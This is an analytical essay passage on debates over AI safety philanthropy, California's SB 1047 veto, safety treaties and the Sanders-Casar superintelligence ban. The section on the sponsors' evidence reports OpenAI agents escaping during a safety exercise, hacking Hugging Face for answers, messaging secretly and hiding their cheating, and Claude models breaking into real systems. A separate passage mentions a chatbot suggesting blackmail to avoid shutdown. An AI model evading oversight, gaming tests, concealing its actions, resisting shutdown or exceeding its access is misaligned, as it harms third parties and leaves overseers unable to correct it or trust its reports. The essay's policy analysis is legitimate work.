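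David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went much further than the tally. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI and said that "propaganda money" had reshaped the debate. His evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to measure the effect of one group of donors, and the poll question did not ask about extinction.

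Thierer does not appear to have written about this money since the 2024 paper. The billion-dollar tally comes from Weiss-Blatt, and Sacks made the charge of propaganda.

### How large the giving is now

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It directed over $1 billion that year across all its causes, which include malaria vaccines, housing and farm animals. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a 2024 total of $168 million for a wider category that also covers security and the training of new people.

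Larger totals require the same care. Pirate Wires (2026), a publication hostile to effective altruism, reported that six grantmakers aligned with the movement gave $1.25 billion in 2025, but did not say how much of it went to AI. Coefficient expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* noted that roughly half of that is for global health charities.

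Much more money may follow. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) expected well over $100 billion for philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI go public at prices above their latest valuations. This creates a conflict of interest that Sacks did not mention, because, as The Next Web pointed out, the budget for examining AI companies would rise and fall with their share prices. Moskovitz and another major safety donor, Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and safety advocate, has warned that many in the movement may be "too cozy with AI companies" to propose measures that would hurt those companies. If he is right, the money could make the movement too timid, the reverse of Thierer's complaint.

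### What the money bought

The critics claim that the donors changed which topics Washington discusses and caused a false belief to spread. These two claims need different evidence.

The first claim is well supported, partly by the donors' own statements. Coefficient Giving says it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training program for safety researchers. MATS now takes around 100 people in each cohort and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in the field. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy gave dozens of people who had worked mostly behind the scenes for years much of the credit for concrete progress on the worst AI risks, arguably including chip export controls.

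The Washington fellowships had lasting effects too. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* describes how the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helps fund, placed fellows in government offices and think tanks. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile written for donors, says that every fellow who finished the program stayed in policy or public service. Neither source shows what Congress would have discussed without the fellows. ChatGPT would have put AI on Congress's agenda anyway, but legislators would probably have paid less attention to extinction.

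The second claim also has some support. Weiss-Blatt reports in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) that the Future of Life Institute gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups worried about existential risk. Safety groups have also begun paying people with large online audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) found that one paid YouTube collaboration brought the British group ControlAI 1.6 million views, while all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000.

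The same article gives the clearest example of what Thierer calls threat inflation. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, released one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down, but the video flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

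However, reaching people does not always convince them. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, behind lost jobs and damage to human relationships. A majority may tell pollsters that AI threatens humanity and still worry more about work. The pause letter is also poor evidence that belief in doom is spreading. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite interviews with early signatories, most of whom did not expect the apocalyptic scenario and cared more about present problems. Some of the most alarmed people also have no rich patrons. Stop AI, a small group that has blockaded OpenAI's doors, consists largely of volunteers, and Weiss-Blatt herself contrasts it with the organizations that effective-altruist billionaires fund.

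The claim also requires the belief to be false, which funding records cannot show. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. That is stronger evidence against people who say doom is near and certain than against Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that his organization took up AI because it saw "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

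### Does it matter who pays?

Open Philanthropy responded to Sacks and Weiss-Blatt, not to Thierer. Its spokesperson told Roytburg that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that the organization supported nonpartisan work to manage them. Berger defends the funding by arguing that philanthropy can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people it has trained. This explanation of the purpose is reasonable, but it also confirms that the donors hope to shape regulation.

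Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave the more important reply in the same article. He said that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". A donor's motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but the check has to look at the evidence about AI.

Some prominent people also came to fear AI without the donors' money. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risk. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their companies, although many of them stand to become very rich when those companies go public. The employees are less independent than Hinton, because MATS alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest companies.

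Thierer should get the benefit of Adelstein's rule too. R Street is a nonprofit that depends on donors, and any technology company among them would have an interest in light regulation. That would be a reason to check his evidence, but it would not weaken his arguments about treaties and enforcement. The 2024 paper advises readers to ask about motives and names the main donors behind both open letters on AI risk, so it should also have named those behind R Street and the Abundance Institute.

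The comparison should also include industry money. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, on all subjects, according to Lazzaro. One campaigner for more safety funding put the AI industry's federal lobbying at $105 million for 2025. He or she also counted $125 million held by a super PAC (a committee that can spend without limit on elections) linked to OpenAI, and $65 million that Meta was spending to elect friendly state officials. Those sums pay for direct political influence, whereas most of Coefficient's $157 million for technical safety paid for research. Safety donors have spent heavily on creating experts, but Sacks leaves out the companies on the other side when he describes a debate dominated by the donors' money.

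## 2024 to 2026: safety bills, treaties and the proposed ban on superintelligence

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener meant to prevent AI catastrophes. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down, hire outside auditors every year and report dangerous incidents to the state. The "critical harms" they would have had to guard against included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

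### The veto in California

The R Street Institute published Thierer's *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism* the next day. His main objection was that the bill treated building a powerful system as dangerous in itself. He argued that laws should regulate "real-world outputs and system performance" rather than a system's capabilities. He called the bill's threshold arbitrary and its harms hypothetical. He also complained that it applied to companies outside California, which meant that similar laws in other states would leave developers with a confusing mass of rules.

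That last complaint is a good reason to prefer a federal law. The rule about outputs is harder to apply to a catastrophe. Officials can examine and correct discriminatory decisions made by a lender's software, but if a model helps someone build a weapon, the output may be an attack. A developer has to test the model's capabilities to discover that danger beforehand. Thierer says regulators may act on "provable risks", so he could accept a worrying test result as proof, but he does not say who should have to run the test.

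Thierer's own examples of good regulation also go further than his rule. He points to the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration, which already oversee AI in aircraft and medicine and must approve many products before anyone can sell them. He likes that each agency sticks to one industry, though he thinks they are sometimes too strict. A general-purpose model does not belong to any one industry, so neither agency would be responsible for it.

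Thierer praised Newsom's reasons for the veto, but he quoted only the end of a key sentence, where the governor worries about curtailing innovation. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* quotes the beginning, where Newsom warns that smaller models may prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. KQED reported that he told legislators the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom was complaining that the bill covered too few models, which is nearly the opposite of Thierer's objection.

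Newsom was closer to Thierer's view when he objected that the bill set strict standards for "even the most basic functions" of a large system (Fortune, 2024). But the law firm Linklaters noted that he agreed with Wiener on the need for safety protocols and proactive guardrails. Two years later, he ordered officials to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, as Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

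Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in overseeing massive corporations. In a California State Senate press release, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the influence of the "deep pocketed tech industry". Neither addressed Thierer's rule about outputs or appears to have replied to him directly.

In a letter to Newsom, technology groups said that the harms the bill was meant to prevent were "theoretical" while the damage to California's economy was "all too real". One of Thierer's R Street colleagues quoted the letter in The American Spectator's *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*. The contrast is unfair because the bill never took effect, so its economic damage was also theoretical.

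### American leadership as a safety policy

Thierer returned to international agreements in January 2025 with *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, written with Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute. McBride and Thierer (2025) repeat his 2023 points about rivals and cheating, and also argue for American dominance. They think global AI safety depends mainly on continued American leadership, because China would otherwise shape the world's AI systems and the rules for them. They support talks between governments but oppose any binding limit on American developers.

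They also raise the problem of alignment, or making AI act as people want. Research suggests that people within a single country disagree about what an aligned model looks like, so McBride and Thierer doubt that countries with different political systems could agree. They worry that a treaty limiting what AI can do would also limit speech, and that other governments would press the United States to give up some First Amendment protections. They also argue that inspectors would need deep access to models, data and proprietary code. Companies had already refused to give the first government AI safety institutes early access to their systems.

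The disagreement over values is a serious obstacle to a treaty on how chatbots should discuss politics. It matters much less for a treaty that limits the size of training runs, since governments can agree on a number without agreeing on what is fair. Counting chips would also let inspectors do much of the checking without reading anyone's code. McBride and Thierer reply, in effect, that this will not work for long. They accept that training the best systems takes vast resources today but say this is changing rapidly.

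Safety advocates continued to draft treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and recommended a treaty that would put developers under strict oversight above a set amount of compute. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, August 2025) presented a draft treaty that Scher wrote with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organization. Neither work is a reply to McBride and Thierer's essay, which seems to have received no direct reply.

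### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It goes much further than SB 1047, which would have let developers build large models if they took precautions.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the first definition covers any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work. The second covers any system that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then do so. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had included systems that merely "match" human performance.

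A second ban would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including a system's ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, deceive humans, modify its own functions, and help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

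The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold and close to outside estimates of what GPT-4 took in 2023. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

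People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Five days after the bill was introduced, Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman responded in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They call the bill's measures some of the most radical in the history of American legislation. They object to the prison terms, the "indeterminate" pause and the new department, and expect the bill to severely damage innovation, competition, national security and free speech. Their concern about speech follows from the argument Thierer had made with McBride that limiting what AI can do also limits what people can say and learn with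 it.

Their objection to the pause is strong because the pause has no end date. Congress could keep it going for years by withholding the department's money, and a president could do the same by leaving the department's posts empty. The pause would also bind American companies whether or not China stopped. In 2023 Thierer and his co-authors had wrongly described the pause letter as a call for a unilateral halt, but the description fits this bill. The sponsors want the State Department to seek a worldwide ban. Sanders told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, but Reagan kept building weapons during the negotiations.

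The prison terms look worse next to the list of precursor traits, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argued two months later. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, and both abilities are on the list. If the sponsors are right, the bill would outlaw products that companies already sell. Its criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true of smaller and simpler systems, but engineers at leading laboratories could still face the penalties.

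The economic objection is weaker. Thierer and Thielman cite a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, one of the largest private building programs since the railroads. That figure does not measure how much the resulting AI will be worth or how dangerous it will be. It is also hard to reconcile with Thierer's claim that nobody could monitor AI development, because inspectors could easily find construction on that scale, even if they would have trouble finding a program on a laptop.

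Thierer and Thielman also say the ban contradicts Sanders's earlier plans to give the public a share of AI profits, since a restricted industry would earn less. They suggest his true purpose may be government control. But a senator can consistently want to tax an industry and ban its most dangerous product, and the bill's merits do not depend on Sanders's motives.

### The sponsors' evidence

Sanders and Casar defended the bill mostly by pointing to what had happened that summer. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders' office describes how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents escaped during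 a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment and tried to hide their cheating.

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins of its own between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company said it had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models broke into real systems, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

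These incidents weaken the charge of threat inflation. Thierer had asked for actual problems instead of anticipated ones, and AI systems breaking into other companies' computers is an actual problem. The sponsors still overstate it a little by describing all the incidents as AI "escaping human control". The Claude models were carrying out a hacking exercise that people had assigned them and had accidentally connected to the real world. That is bad, but it is very different from an AI system trying to destroy humanity.

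Thierer could fairly describe the summer as an example of trial and error working. The companies found the failures, disclosed them and could correct them, and nobody died. Hugging Face could presumably use existing law against OpenAI. But this worked because the failures were small enough to recover from, which is the condition Harford had set for trial and error. If a more capable system went unnoticed for two weeks, the damage might be too great to recover from.

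The sponsors also argued that the companies had already promised to stop if their models became more dangerous than their safeguards could handle. OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" in that case, and Meta and Anthropic had made similar promises. Sanders and Casar say none of them has done much to keep its word. Some employees at AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

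Not all safety advocates wanted this bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". By November, Casar himself was promoting a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Reason points out that the September bill uses that term once and never defines it.

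### Failed doomsdays

Two of Thierer's R Street colleagues made a simpler argument in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. In *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (R Street Institute, 2026), Marc Hyden recalls that some people expected the world to end in December 2012 because of the Mayan calendar, and that the climate activist Greta Thunberg "seemed to forecast an apocalypse by 2023". In *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI*, Greenhut (2026) jokes about building a bunker and wonders how one of Coxon's colleagues arrived at a more than 10 percent chance that AI would destroy the human race.

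That colleague was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes the figure as his personal estimate for the next decade and notes that he considers current models low-risk. Greenhut's question is reasonable because the figure is one expert's judgment and very uncertain.

Hyden's argument from past predictions is flawed because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to count it. Anyone who looks back on such predictions will find that they all failed, whether the risk was large or small. The Mayan calendar is also a poor comparison for AI because the people who relied on it had no relevant evidence, whereas Hubinger works on the systems he worries about.

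If humanity survives the decade, that will be only weak evidence against Hubinger's view. Suppose a reader thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10 percent or zero. After ten years of survival, the reader should lower the probability that the 10 percent figure was right from 50 percent to about 47 percent (0.45 ÷ 0.95). Coxon's warning is easier to test, because people will probably be alive at the end of 2027 to see whether AI is out of control.

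In July 2026, Thierer used failed predictions in the R Street Institute's *AI and the jobs apocalypse that wasn't*, which opens with a series of gloomy headlines about robots and unemployment. Failed predictions are better evidence about disasters that people survive than about extinction, because economists can check headlines about unemployment against the number of people in work but have no similar check for extinction.

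In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026), James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute considered calls for a ban "inevitable" because people across the political spectrum dislike the risk and disruption of market capitalism. Some supporters surely do, but this hardly explains why engineers who chose to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind support a ban.

Hyden proposes that companies regulate themselves. He cites an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. But Amodei also called for cooperation between governments, and Hyden reports that some industry leaders were asking for more regulation. Hyden admits that agreeing on safety is easier than "acting in unison", the collective action problem Hendrycks described in 2023.

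### Would rivals accept limits?

McBride and Thierer had written that global safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". Events in late 2026 only partly tested this claim. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act. Two more proposals came on 30 November.

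Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and that each laboratory show it has adequate safeguards before passing a limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that they suggested basing the limits on how well a model predicts text. Thierer said in 2023 that he knew of no sensible threshold for deciding which models to control. To adopt this one, laboratories would have to agree that a model's skill at predicting text measures its danger.

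On the same day, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

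Neither proposal is binding, but they show that some leading competitors and governments want shared limits, so Thierer's picture of a race in which nobody wants to slow down is too simple. It is unclear whether China would accept such limits or keep to them. The G20 may also be a difficult place to start. Forkast reported that on 2 September all its members had endorsed principles that advise against creating new AI regulators.

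Donald Trump was another obstacle to an international agreement. In the week the Sanders-Casar bill appeared, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Thierer had expected illiberal governments to wreck an agreement, but for the moment Washington was at least as unwilling as Beijing to accept one.

Thierer does not appear to have responded to either November proposal. His essay with Thielman, apparently his latest on the subject, shows no change of view. In June he had written in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control, and that the argument for it "is always the same".
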